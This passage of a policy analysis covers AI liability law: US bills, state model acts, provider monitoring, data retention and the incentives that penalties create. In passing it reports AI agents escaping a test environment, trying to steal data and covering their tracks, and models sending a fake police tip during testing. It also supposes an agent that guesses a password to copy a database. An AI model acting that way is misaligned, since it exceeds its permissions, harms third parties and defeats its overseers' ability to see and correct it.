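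In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, a question left for a later stage of the case.

On Lin's reasoning, Workday would be liable for its own part in the decisions, so this is not strictly an upstream penalty. If an employer's own engineers built a screening tool on a foundation model, the model's provider would look more like the maker of the spreadsheet. The case still suggests a reason to pursue suppliers even when their customers can pay. An employer that rejects 30 older applicants may see no pattern, while its supplier can compare results across thousands of employers.

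### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. President Trump has suggested that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

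On October 9 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify any consequences for companies that refused. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

None of this settles how a provider and a deployer should share liability. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Bessent's principle seems to put all the responsibility on "creators", but that word could describe either company, since the debt firm created its chat service and the model provider created the model.

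Relying on existing law is also in some tension with resisting proposals to strengthen it. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, existing federal law gives a victim little help against a provider that only kept serving a bad customer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has called for new AI rules and for developer liability, which Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

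### When nobody intended the crime

A supplier is usually liable only if someone further down the chain has committed a wrong. If a company hires a hacker, a supplier that helped might be liable, but an AI agent can cause the same damage without anyone intending it. Suppose the debt charity asks its agent to find a client's current address, and the agent guesses a password and copies a creditor's customer database. An employee who did that deliberately could be guilty of a crime, but the charity asked only for an address, and the model's provider didn't know the creditor existed.

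The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If the charity committed no crime, the provider could not have aided one either.

The gap is probably narrower than that sentence suggests. The creditor could still sue the charity or the provider for negligence, although it would have to show who was careless, and courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss. A 2025 California statute also stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, but the creditor would still have to prove the rest of its case.

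Several of the incidents that worried Congress involved no deployer. In one, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). OpenAI was running those agents itself. Such incidents are a reason to make developers liable for their own operations, but they don't help much in deciding whether a provider should pay for what a customer does.

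### Five proposals for liability

Three federal proposals deal directly with who should pay:

- The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It concerns hacking by AI agents.
- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service.

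The Future of Life Institute, which favours strict liability for the most advanced models, has also written bills for state legislators to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers disasters, and its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers defective models more generally.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Defence | Effect on deployers | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
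| AI LEAD Act | Harm from careless design, missing warnings, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | The developer, and a deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused the system | Reasonable care, but not for dangerous defects or broken warranties | May leave the case if the developer can be sued and can pay | Mainly the developer's own, though it must allow for foreseeable misuse |
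| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent | The agent's operator, its developer or both | For developers, reasonable safeguards | Liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage | Others' conduct, combined with the developer's own failure |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm caused by an agent | The developer | Reasonable care is no defence | Victims can turn to the developer | Others' conduct, when a customer runs the agent |
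| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | A disaster caused by a frontier model | Frontier developers | Reasonable care is no defence | Exempt from this liability; cannot be made to indemnify the developer | Others' conduct as well as the developer's own |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Harm from a defective frontier model | Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed | No defect, or an unforeseeable alteration by someone else | Share liability, but cannot be made to indemnify the developer | Each company's own, including its safeguards against misuse |

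None of the three federal proposals is law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists that bill as "Introduced", the first stage, and the CLAIM Act is still a draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

### How a deployer leaves the case

Suppose a charity buys a finished chatbot, and the chatbot wrongly tells a client that a debt has expired. The client stops paying and loses $30,000. The AI LEAD Act covers financial injury, unlike the EU's directive, so the client could sue both the charity and the chatbot's developer. The court would have to dismiss the charity if it asked, provided that three conditions held:

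1. The developer is in the case and within the court's power.
2. The developer can pay any likely judgment.
3. The charity has not substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it.

If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the charity can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. This is the reverse of the residual liability Hay and Spier recommend, in which the supplier pays what its customer can't. It gives deployers a reason to choose developers that are solvent and easy to sue. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but would not ensure that they have money there.

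The exit from liability may be of little use to businesses that build on a foundation model, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system and counts an application as an AI system. A charity that wrote its own chat service on a hosted model could therefore be liable as the service's developer.

The model's developer can also influence which deployers can leave the case. A deployer cannot leave if it intentionally misuses the system "contrary to its intended use", and the developer can specify that use. If the developer's terms excluded financial advice, a charity that knowingly offered it might have to stay in the case. EU law has a similar weakness, because an AI provider can avoid some duties to its customers by telling them not to build high-risk systems.

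The debt firm would be liable for its deliberate misuse, but the provider's liability is less clear. The bill makes developers strictly liable for a product that is "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Fraud is foreseeable, but the victims would still have to persuade a court that a model able to write polite messages about debt is defective.

Even if the victims succeeded, they might recover only part of their loss. When developer and deployer are both at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". These terms conflict, because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole loss from either party. If the court attributed a quarter of the $400,000 to the provider and read the clause as limiting the provider's liability to that portion, the provider would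 owe $100,000. With the firm's remaining $20,000, the victims would recover $120,000, whereas ordinary joint and several liability would allow them to recover the full $400,000.

The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. The law would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. This retroactive liability would compensate victims, but it couldn't deter conduct that had already happened.

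### The bill on hacking by agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law and add criminal and civil liability. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

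The developer's test is close to liability for failure to supervise. The leading developers test their models for hacking ability before release, so most would meet its knowledge requirement, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Reasonableness is easier to judge for a hosted model, because the developer can limit what an account does. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a court would have to decide whether such safeguards were ever reasonable.

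Oddly, this test is stricter for the developer than for the operator. If a company carelessly gives its agent access to the open internet and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the company might escape liability because it did not know what the agent would do. The developer could be liable for something it should have known. That arrangement may be sensible if the developer is better able to stop the attack. But the company chose what to connect the agent to, and the bill's new test gives it little reason to ask about the risks beforehand. The bill would work better if the operator also had to take reasonable precautions.

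Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under the draft, reasonable care would not protect a developer whose agent caused harm, so the creditor with the stolen database would not have to prove the developer was careless. This rule addresses Weil's problem more completely than the Hawley–Murphy bill. It also raises Hay and Spier's pricing problem, because a developer that could not tell its customers apart would have to recover the cost of the most dangerous agents from all of them.

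### Model bills that void indemnities

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act comes closest to penalizing only the model's developer. It applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer is one that has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run, though a state could set a different threshold. Deployers, cloud companies and users are exempt from the new liability but remain liable under other laws.

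Suppose criminals use a hosted model to shut down a region's electricity, causing losses of $3 billion, and the police recover $1 million. The developer would owe the whole loss, even if its safeguards were the best in the industry. The bill has no exception for deliberate misuse, though the developer might argue that the criminals, not the model, caused the harm. The state could add civil penalties, which have no cap in cases involving critical infrastructure. The total could then exceed the harm. In Hua and Spier's model, a penalty well above the harm can lead to so much monitoring that society gains nothing.

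The case for making the developer pay is strong here because almost nobody who causes $3 billion of harm can pay for it. It is weaker if the deployer is a large bank that could pay. Under the bill, the developer could claim contributions from other developers but not from the bank, and any promise by the bank to indemnify the developer would be void. Victims could still sue the bank under ordinary law, but suing the developer would be easier, so the bank would have less reason to be careful.

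The Frontier AI Product Liability Act divides responsibility more evenly. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm could have to pay the full loss, and could then recover the others' shares from them. Courts would judge whether a model was defective by considering the developer's testing, its defences against misuse, and whether it monitored use and had a way to receive and investigate complaints. A court might therefore find a model defective because its provider ignored complaints about a dangerous medical app, even if the model itself had not changed. The debt firm's clients would probably gain nothing, because state product liability law generally does not compensate people who have lost only money.

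A developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify. A change would also not qualify if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible, so developers of open models would rarely have this defence.

Both model bills cancel any contract that makes a deployer indemnify a frontier developer for liability under them. The charity in the first section, which has to cover OpenAI for claims related to the charity's application, would no longer have to cover claims under these bills. The AI LEAD Act is less clear because it bans contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability but does not mention indemnities in favour of the developer. Developers could argue that such indemnities are still allowed because they do not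 reduce what the victim can claim.

Voiding every indemnity goes further than necessary. A small software company can't test a foundation model properly and should not have to insure the model's developer. But a bank that has promised to cover losses caused by knowingly ignoring the developer's warnings has a reason to heed them. A narrower rule could void indemnities only for harm that the deployer could not reasonably have prevented.

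### Proposals limited to the provider's own conduct

Other proposals would penalise a developer for its own failures, whether or not a customer did anything wrong. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties. Even this seemed to be more than the White House wanted. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

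The draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, a phrase quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That might block the Future of Life Institute's bill on disasters, which declares the development and training of frontier models abnormally dangerous. General state laws on negligence or fraud would be more likely to survive, because they don't single out AI.

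In September, senators were discussing a duty of care for developers. Under their draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give deployers as well as developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety can fall when only deployers have to meet a standard, which gives some support to covering both.

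California's and New York's laws on advanced models also concern the developer's own conduct, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Texas explicitly rejected upstream penalties in its AI law, which took effect in January 2026. That law does not make a company liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system.

### Objections to developer liability

Some opponents of the bills want to protect developers, and others want to protect users. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models on a client's behalf. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The argument is that a doctor who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. It resembles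 the Cato Institute's case against making AI companies liable for securities violations and has the same limitation, because a fraudulent clinic would have the information but would not want to use it safely.

Pearson (2026) proposes a "negligence shield" for end users, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for existing forms of liability to work well. The shield makes sense for a client who followed a chatbot's advice. It seems harder to justify for a business that connects an agent to its customers' bank accounts, which is also a user of AI in a sense but chose to take the risk.

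The industry objects most strongly to restrictions on open models. 葉 reported that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought they were more likely to do the opposite. His company sells hosted access, so he has a commercial interest as well as a safety argument.

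Liability could have an effect similar to the ban discussed in the companies' letter. Under the model bill on disasters, whoever releases a frontier model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe it causes in the next five years, even through a modified copy. A developer could be sure of avoiding this liability only by not releasing the weights. Supporters may think that is right for the most dangerous models, but then the law should identify those models in advance. The bill applies to any frontier model capable of causing a catastrophe, and a developer may not be able to tell before release whether its model qualifies.

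Another problem with the AI LEAD Act is its breadth. Its definition includes software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" to help make decisions, so it could apply to an old credit-scoring program as well as to a chatbot. Some AI companies are less worried, including Bria AI, an image-model developer that endorsed the bill. Its strategy chief said, however, that the bill's greatest value would come from clear standards, not from punishment after the fact. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would bring many of the lawsuits, also endorsed the bill.

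Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto the bills, but he would have to explain why a liability bill conflicts with his administration's preferred approach to AI safety.

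## What a model provider can see and stop

Several of the American bills would make a provider's liability depend on whether it had reasonable safeguards or should have known about a danger. Both tests depend on what the provider can observe, which varies with how the deployer accesses the model.

### Who holds the prompts and responses

The table shows what happened to business customers' data in late 2026, according to OpenAI's data rules, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for reselling other companies' models.

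| Form of access | Prompts and responses kept | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service, standard terms | OpenAI: usually up to 30 days. Anthropic's most capable models: at least 30 days | The provider |
| Resale through AWS | Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1: everything, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's hosted models: suspicious traffic only, for up to 30 days | AWS, which does not share them with the model provider |
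| OpenAI account with zero data retention | Nothing after each request, except suspected child abuse images | The deployer, if it keeps them |
| Open weights on the deployer's own computers | Whatever the deployer chooses to keep | The deployer |

Even the standard logs may not last long enough. A client of the debt firm might take two months to discover that nobody had contacted her creditors. By then, OpenAI would normally have deleted the messages that persuaded her to pay. It can keep data longer to protect other people from harm, but it would need to suspect something within the first 30 days.

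When a deployer buys through AWS, the model provider depends on AWS to monitor how the model is used. AWS says some model providers make human review by AWS staff a condition of access. AWS can also suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer questions about its use. A penalty on the model provider alone would therefore not reach AWS, which holds the evidence, although the provider could respond by demanding closer monitoring in its contract with AWS.

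With zero data retention, OpenAI's older safety systems check each request separately, so they can miss serious misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that automatically searches for such patterns and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can act on the alert, but its staff can't read the messages.

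*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that Anthropic designed, which sends alerts to the customer so that the customer's own staff can investigate. This works well if a criminal has stolen a bank's password, but it would be useless against the debt firm, which would receive a warning about its own fraud. The firm probably wouldn't qualify for either system, because both companies decide which customers are eligible. OpenAI also makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which shifts some of the supervision to those customers.

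A provider of open weights does not see how deployers use the model. If a deployer runs it on rented computers, the cloud company could in principle watch for misuse. But AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention rules it applies to OpenAI's other models.

### Violations that depend on context

Some material, most clearly child abuse images, is illegal wherever it appears, so a provider can identify it without knowing anything about the customer. Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 pieces of child abuse content from its own services to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half.

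Most business offences are harder for a provider to recognise. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that nobody can properly assess concrete harms by examining a model apart from its use.

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve each loan, and the bank's decisions discriminate against an ethnic group. The provider sees each applicant's income, debts and job, and the model's recommendation, which may look sensible on its own. The discrimination appears only when someone compares many decisions and finds that, among applicants with similar finances, the bank approved 62% of one ethnic group and 48% of another. The bank has records of its final decisions and of who repaid, and a regulator can demand them. The provider could test the model with pairs of invented applications that differ only in the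 applicant's name. That might reveal a bias in the model, but it wouldn't reveal a rule that the bank applies after the model answers.

The provider could ask the bank for its results, but Reed and colleagues suggest that companies in the AI supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

The provider can read the debt firm's messages, but they don't show that the firm never intended to negotiate with creditors. An instruction to pose as a team of human advisers would be a warning sign. The creditors could confirm that nobody had called them, and a few complaints would probably be better evidence of fraud than thousands of chats.

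Fraudsters sometimes leave much clearer evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create images of forged passports and legal notices, and to keep records of its workers' debts and fines. Even so, OpenAI began investigating because of a lead from WhatsApp, and it couldn't verify how much the victims had lost. That network used ChatGPT directly, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case closer to a deployer's, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia that combined manual prompts with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages, so each provider may have only part of the evidence.

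**A medical product sold without approval.** Suppose a company uses a model to advertise a home test for heart disease. The provider sees the medical claims but doesn't know whether a regulator has approved the test or whether the company has started selling it. An honest manufacturer might draft the same advertisement while it waits for approval. The company and the regulator know whether the test is approved, and anyone can look it up if the regulator publishes a register of approved products. Of the three violations, this is the easiest for a provider to check, because it could ask for an approval number. But the rules vary by country, and some health products don't need approval.

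A duty to prevent all three would therefore require very different things of the provider. The provider could reasonably ask for the approval number and investigate complaints about the debt firm, but it could do little about the bank's lending decisions without taking over much of the regulator's work.

Wang and colleagues note that the law seldom holds the makers of general-purpose products responsible for uses they couldn't foresee, such as crimes planned by telephone. But they think model providers should bear some responsibility, partly because providers keep control over the systems they release. The telephone comparison fits open weights better than hosted access, since a telephone maker doesn't handle each call the way a host handles each request.

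### What providers do now

Providers already remove many accounts without facing penalties for their deployers' conduct. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. Anthropic doesn't separate consumers from businesses, so the figures don't show how many deployers it cut off.

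Banned users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of the year, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. That isn't a reliable error rate, because most banned users didn't appeal and Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions.

Both companies also publish reports on serious misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Accounts and networks are different units, so the totals aren't comparable. Neither total includes misuse that the company missed, which a regulator would need to know about to judge the company's monitoring.

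Providers can make some checks before they grant access. Anthropic has introduced identity checks for certain capabilities, according to a copy of its policy in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Restricting a model to approved partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos, lets a provider investigate each customer before anything goes wrong. This is practical for a dangerous ability that few customers need, but much less practical for an ability like writing messages about debt.

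Providers also use automated filters to check requests as they arrive, much as brokers check orders before sending them to an exchange. But a filter that judges a request by its content can't tell whether a customer has medical approval.

### OpenAI and the FoloToy teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singaporean company FoloToy. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail. With an optional model from the French company Mistral, it told the researchers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

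OpenAI suspended FoloToy that month for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy withdrew its AI toys from sale, did what it called a full week of review and testing, and resumed sales before the end of the month. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's website was offering customers OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. But AFP, also citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance.

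In 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggested that FoloToy's claim might be false or that it might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Parents had no easy way to find out which model the toys used.

OpenAI acted quickly once PIRG published its findings, so bad publicity can prompt a provider to act without a legal penalty. But the problem came to light only when researchers tested a teddy bear, even though the bear was using OpenAI's model. The suspension also didn't keep the product off the market for long, and couldn't fix the answers from Mistral's model.

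PIRG later tested how companies vet new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. The testers then took less than 15 minutes on each of three platforms to build a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear. Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use it.

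OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automated checks to protect minors. It had earlier said that toymakers were responsible for keeping children safe. A sign-up question wouldn't stop a fraudster, who could lie, but FoloToy sold teddy bears openly and would probably have answered truthfully. OpenAI could then have tested the bear.

### When looking creates liability

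As the CompuServe and Prodigy cases showed, a rule that bases liability on knowledge can discourage a company from checking what its users do. Under such a rule, zero data retention would protect a model provider from lawsuits as well as its customers' privacy. A regulator couldn't easily tell which purpose mattered more to the provider, because honest customers also want their data deleted.

Strict liability can also discourage monitoring, even though it removes ignorance as a defence. Jennifer Arlen showed this in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), which analysed companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring prevents some crimes, but it also produces evidence that helps the authorities penalise the company for the rest. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off monitoring less.

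The same reasoning applies to a provider and its deployers. Suppose 100 dishonest deployers each use a model to commit one fraud, and the provider owes a penalty of 20 for each fraud the authorities trace to it. Without monitoring, the authorities trace 10 frauds, which costs the provider 200. With monitoring, the provider prevents 40 frauds, but its records help the authorities trace 18 of the other 60. Its bill rises to 360, even though fraud has fallen by 40%. Doubling the penalty gives the provider even more reason not to monitor, because monitoring then adds 320 to its bill instead of 160.

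Arlen considered alternatives such as a negligence rule and reduced fines. The table shows how three changes would affect the provider in this example, excluding monitoring costs.

| Rule | Provider pays if it doesn't monitor | Provider pays if it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 200 | 360 |
| Duty to monitor, with no penalty for a provider that fulfils it | 200 | 0 |
| Half the penalty for a provider that monitors and reports what it finds | 200 | 180 |
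| Strict liability, but the authorities can't use the provider's monitoring records against it | 200 | 120 |

A duty to monitor gives the provider the strongest incentive, but a regulator setting the standard would have to decide whether a provider may offer zero data retention, and to which customers.

A penalty discount for providers that report misconduct encourages monitoring only if it is large. In this example, the discount must exceed 44% before monitoring saves the provider money, and must be larger still if monitoring has a cost. Mastercard's discount of at least 75% for banks that used an approved monitoring company would have been enough. Protecting the provider from having its records used against it also helps, and the authorities could still use those records against the deployer.

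A safe harbour would free the provider from liability if it took listed steps, such as verifying customers and investigating complaints. This resembles a duty to monitor, except that the provider knows in advance exactly what to do. But it has little reason to do anything else, even after fraudsters change their methods.

Liability rules could also affect what providers publish. OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network describes forged documents and conversations about victims' losses. If liability depended on what a provider knew, a victim's lawyer would want to know when that material first appeared in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI currently faces little risk of having to pay for such frauds, which may make it more willing to describe them and share evidence with other companies.

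### The cost to confidentiality

When providers monitor more closely, more people or computers examine information that businesses have promised to protect. In June 2026 Anthropic required customers who used Fable 5 through AWS to let it keep their prompts and responses for 30 days and to allow human review. For earlier models on Bedrock, this data had stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that regulated businesses would have to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for processing the data. Health companies didn't know whether their privacy agreements with AWS covered Anthropic. European customers worried that American authorities could demand the data, and one German practitioner called the requirement "a deal breaker".

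In August, OpenAI promised a way to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, while Anthropic still required retention, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its policy less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero data retention until its new system is ready. The company says it developed that system with more than 100 customers, including large banks and health companies.

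Competition for these customers therefore pushed providers towards keeping less data. An upstream penalty would push them to keep more, and some of the risk would fall on people who have no contract with the provider. The debt charity's clients may tell its chatbot about an illness or a divorce without knowing that another company runs the model. If one deployer in 1,000 is dishonest, a provider that keeps everyone's messages also stores the conversations of the 999 honest deployers' customers. A thief could steal those records, or a court could order the provider to hand them over.

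A provider could reasonably monitor a large, regulated bank less closely than an unknown firm. The bank can pay for the harm it causes, so Hay and Spier's argument for making its supplier liable is weak in this case. But a small clinic has secrets as sensitive as a bank's and less bargaining power to protect them.

OpenAI's new system could be a compromise if the company extended it to small deployers. OpenAI would receive an alert without seeing the messages, and a deployer could choose to share them to contest a suspension. The debt firm would have to reveal its fraud or lose its account. An honest clinic could show that it had done nothing wrong, if the law allowed it to share its patients' conversations.

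## Legitimate customers who lose access

A provider that would be penalised for its deployers' conduct can monitor them, but turning away the ones that look risky is often cheaper. Some of the businesses it turns away will be honest.

### When a provider refuses a customer

Suppose the debt charity applies for access to a hosted model. The provider would make a margin of $500 a year from it. The total value of the arrangement, including the provider's margin and the benefit to the charity's clients, would be $5,000. If the charity broke the law with the model, it would cause $100,000 of harm, and the provider would owe a penalty of the same amount. If *p* is the probability of a violation:

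- the provider refuses if *p* × $100,000 is more than $500, which means a risk above 0.5%;
- society is better off refusing only if *p* × $100,000 is more than $5,000, which means a risk above 5%.

At a risk of 2%, the provider expects to pay $2,000 in penalties, so it refuses the charity to avoid losing $1,500. Society loses $3,000, which is the $5,000 of value minus the $2,000 of expected harm. The provider wrongly excludes every such customer with a risk between 0.5% and 5%.

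The gap arises because the provider pays for all the harm but keeps only a tenth of the value. In the example based on Hua and Spier's model, a penalty equal to the harm did little damage because the provider's price captured everything honest deployers gained.

| Change to the example | Provider refuses above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Penalty of $50,000 | 1% |
| Penalty of $10,000 | 5% |
| Authorities trace only one violation in ten to the provider | 5% |
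| Provider charges each customer for its own risk, up to the total value | 5% |
| Safe harbour for a provider that carries out a $100 check | No limit, for customers that pass |

A penalty of $10,000 sets the right cutoff for refusing service to the charity, but it weakens the provider's reason to take care. A safeguard that costs $200 and cuts the charity's risk from 2% to 1.5% would spare other people $500 of expected harm but save the provider only $50 in expected penalties. The right penalty also varies between customers, and would be $50,000 for one with a total value of $1,000 and the same margin.

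A provider could avoid this problem by charging each customer for its risk, if the provider knew that risk and the customer could afford the price. The charity might not be able to pay an extra $1,500, because most of the benefit goes to its clients. Raising the price for everyone could drive out honest customers first, as Hamdani warned.

Under the safe harbour, the provider makes $400 after paying for the check and has no reason to refuse anyone who passes. That includes a customer with an 8% risk, who costs society $3,000 on average, so the check has to be good at finding such customers. It also has to be cheap, because if it cost $600, the provider would refuse every customer of this size, however safe.

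Better information about applicants helps legitimate customers keep access without reducing the penalty. Suppose 1,000 applicants look alike and 20 of them will break the law. The provider refuses them all because the average risk is 2%. Then a few questions separate them into a group of 900 with three offenders and a group of 100 with 17. The provider accepts the first group, whose risk is about 0.33%, and refuses the second. Both decisions are best for society. Society gains $4.2 million from the information, but the provider gains only $150,000, so it would pay at most $150 per applicant for information worth $4,200 per applicant to society.

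These figures assume that a refused customer cannot get a similar model from another provider. If the charity can, the refusal does less damage. But a fraudster can switch too, so refusing one also prevents less harm.

### Bank accounts and money laundering

Banks have faced this choice for years, because regulators can fine them for handling criminals' money without adequate checks. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office report, used a survey to estimate that almost 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Asked why they limited or refused certain kinds of business, 80% cited closer attention from regulators. Staff at one bank described money-transfer and similar firms as very high risk with very little reward. Another bank had stopped serving wholesalers who exported used clothing to Mexico, because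 it couldn't trace the cash their buyers paid.

Some bankers told GAO that they had reported customers' transactions as suspicious to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they suspected anything. At three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed, policies generally required staff to close an account after a set number of reports, ranging from one to four. An honest customer could therefore lose its account because of a precautionary report.

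The 80% figure is the share of banks that closed at least one account, not the share of customers who lost one. Two very large banks made most of the closures reported for 2016, and they closed less than 0.5% of their accounts.

British figures suggest a larger effect on businesses, although they cover closures for any reason. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a regulator, collected data from 34 banks and payment companies for the year to June 2023. Its report, *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), found that the middle half of these firms closed between 1% and 6.9% of their business accounts. For business applications, the middle half had failure rates between 0.2% and 11.4%. The most common reasons were dormant accounts and concerns about financial crime. The FCA thought the data were too inconsistent to calculate an average.

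Closures have also risen. Banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly because of financial crime in 2024/25, ten times as many as in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). But some of those customers were criminals, and the increase could reflect more crime or better detection as well as more caution.

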